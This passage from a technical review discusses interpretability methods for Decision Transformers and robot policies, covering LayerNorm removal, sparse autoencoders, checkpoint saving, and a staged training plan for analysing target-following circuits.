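| Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
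| XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The loss increases are small, and longer fine-tuning did not remove them. In GPT-2 Small, the usual estimate of each head's direct contribution to the output was wrong by 49% on average with LayerNorm and exact without it. But attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, became no more accurate, so other nonlinear parts of the network must cause its errors.

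Fine-tuning sometimes failed when the gradients exploded, and the larger models needed a lot of tuning. The finished models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.002 to 0.034.

Neither Heimersheim nor Baroni and colleagues tried this on a policy, where a small rise in loss might matter more. With GPT-2 XL, a few sequences raised the average loss on a broader collection of text from 2.4 to 130, while the typical loss barely changed. The problem disappeared when Baroni and colleagues left out text containing tokens absent from the fine-tuning data. Unfamiliar inputs are harder to avoid with a policy, because its own mistakes lead to them.

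Overconfidence could also change behaviour. An agent that samples its actions would explore less, and the multi-game Atari model could choose different target returns, because it uses its own return probabilities to choose them. A trial on a Decision Transformer should therefore compare rollouts, calibration curves and the loss before and after the removal.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders might make it unnecessary to simplify the architecture, because they analyse the activations of a finished model without changing it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains the problem they address: a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several quantities, and a quantity such as the gripper's action is spread over several coordinates.

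A sparse autoencoder learns a larger set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses this version:

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)+c)\right), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

The encoder turns the activation $h$ into 2,048 feature values. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the 64 largest. The decoder then adds up the directions of those features to produce the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, such as "the gripper is closing".

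*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to a policy that resembles a small Decision Transformer. The policy plays a game in which one of two hidden rules determines which bucket each shape belongs in, and it can learn which rule applies only from whether the game accepts its moves. Sparse autoencoders trained on its decision tokens recovered this structure. MemoryDT would be a natural next test because it also has to combine a hidden fact with its current observation.

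Other studies apply the method to robot failures. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares rollouts to find features that are more active when a policy misjudges the state of the scene. This correlation doesn't show that the features cause the failure. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests causes more directly by suppressing features that coincide with particular events. Grant and colleagues report that this reduced the success of two robot policies.

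#### Good reconstructions can still break a policy

Grant and colleagues trained over 520 sparse autoencoders on five robot policies, then ran each policy with the autoencoders' reconstructions in place of the original activations. One version encoded each token separately, and another encoded the average over all action tokens.

| Policy | Parameters | Success, separate tokens | Success, averaged tokens |
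|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3 billion | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 80% | 7% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | 80% | 83% |
| X-VLA | 1 billion | 51% | 80% |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | 67% | 66% |

π0.5 almost always failed with averaged tokens, even though the reconstruction explained over 95% of the variance in its activations. Explained variance is no more reliable a guide to behaviour here than training loss is for a Decision Transformer. The original OpenVLA, which outputs movements as discrete tokens, dropped to 0% success at every layer except the last, because a small error was enough to select a wrong token. Gridworld and Atari models also choose among discrete actions, though from much shorter lists, so they need the same check.

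Part of the damage came from how the researchers put the reconstruction back into the model. When they added it as a correction instead of replacing the activations with it, averaging no longer made three of the policies collapse.

Disabling a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the policy, probably because several features carry the same information. The features can also change with the autoencoder's random starting values. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) cites evidence that they change more with some versions of TopK, the type of autoencoder used in much of this work, than with ReLU alone.

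A sparse autoencoder can't make up for uniform data either. Grant and colleagues point out that if a bowl was always in the same place during training, every feature for the bowl is also a feature for that place. A list of features also doesn't explain how the network computes them, and that explanation is still missing for MemoryDT.

### How large the analysed policies have become

In 2025, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* reported that there was still relatively little mechanistic interpretability work in robotics. The largest policy in the studies by Grant and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT, has 7 billion parameters, 35 times as many as the largest multi-game Decision Transformer.

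Analyses of Decision Transformers have been much smaller. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) used decision trees to interpret the 128 numbers in one model's last hidden state. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* split each action into several tokens so that attention maps could show which part of an action a head attended to.

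Model size alone is a poor measure of progress, though. The robot studies find features and test some of their effects, but Bloom traced a specific behaviour through the weights of an attention head. It is not yet realistic to expect an equally detailed analysis of a 7-billion-parameter model.

#### Starting from a published agent

A researcher can also analyse a published agent instead of training one. Jucys and colleagues did this with VPT and found that it attends to the last four frames and to a few key frames further back in its six-second memory, which may help it stay on course in a task that takes several minutes.

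Published agents can also show planning, which the small gridworld tasks hardly require. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) summarises two examples. In the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, researchers could read the best move several turns ahead from the policy network, and the network's choices depended on that information in some positions. In a recurrent agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers could predict actions about 50 steps in advance, and changing the agent's internal plan changed its actions.

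The obvious Decision Transformer to analyse is the 200-million-parameter Atari model, whose weights are public. Using those weights would save eight days of training on 64 chips. But the analyst couldn't change the training data or repeat the run to see whether the same circuits form again. Loading the weights into software that exposes the internal activations also takes some work.

### Saved checkpoints

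Saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made during training, would let Bloom test his impression that the obstacle model performed well long before it was interpretable. Without them, examining an earlier stage requires training the model again. At four bytes per parameter, a checkpoint takes about 4 megabytes for MemoryDT and 800 megabytes for the large Atari model, so storing even a hundred is practical.

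*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) used checkpoints to track how transformers represent subgoals during training. The study trained six-layer models on goal-directed behaviour in a gridworld, without subgoal labels. It then used linear probes to predict the current subgoal from each layer at different stages of training, with ten seeds. Probe accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network, but near the output it got worse once the model had trained for more than 100,000 steps.

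This complicates Bloom's observation, because longer training made one kind of information harder to read in the last layer. The two results are compatible because a linear probe and a circuit analysis measure different things. But they suggest that longer training may not always make a model easier to analyse, and that an analyst should compare several checkpoints and layers.

The spacing of the checkpoints matters too. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared agents, including one with a four-layer transformer, at 0, 100,000, 500,000, 800,000 and 995,000 steps. Anything that formed and vanished between 100,000 and 500,000 steps would not appear in any of these checkpoints. Saving more often early in training, when a network changes fastest, requires few extra resources.

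### A staged training plan

If someone changed the data, the return input and the architecture together, nobody could tell which change had helped. A safer plan adds difficulties gradually and sets a test for each stage in advance:

| Stage | What to train | Test before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. MiniGrid with varied layouts | One- to three-layer models with LayerNorm, on data from agents of known quality, plus behaviour cloning twins | In each of three seeds, the return achieved rises with the target on unseen combinations of goal position and colour |
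| 2. The same tasks, simpler networks | Models with the return injected by concatenation; then, separately, models with LayerNorm removed by fine-tuning | Scores and calibration curves stay within the spread between seeds, and disabling a component changes full rollouts as its weights predict |
| 3. BabyAI | Models that receive a written instruction and perform longer tasks | Changing the internal direction for an instruction sends the agent to a different object, while a random change of the same size does not |
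| 4. Procgen | Models with image inputs, and sparse autoencoders for them | The agent still succeeds when reconstructions replace its activations, and a second training run has matching features |
| 5. Atari | A model for one game, then for several | A written prediction from the model's internals about an unfamiliar situation proves correct in rollouts |

Every stage should save checkpoints and use the same rollout tests so that results are comparable. One of the two changes in stage 2 may well fail, in which case the plan can continue with the standard return token or with LayerNorm in place. A failure at stage 1 is more serious. If a model doesn't follow its target on a small grid, it has no target-following circuit for an analyst to find, and a larger network trained on the same kind of data would probably have the same fault. Online fine-tuning with a method such as GRPO-DT can weaken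 the model's response to the target, so it should wait until an analyst understands the offline model.
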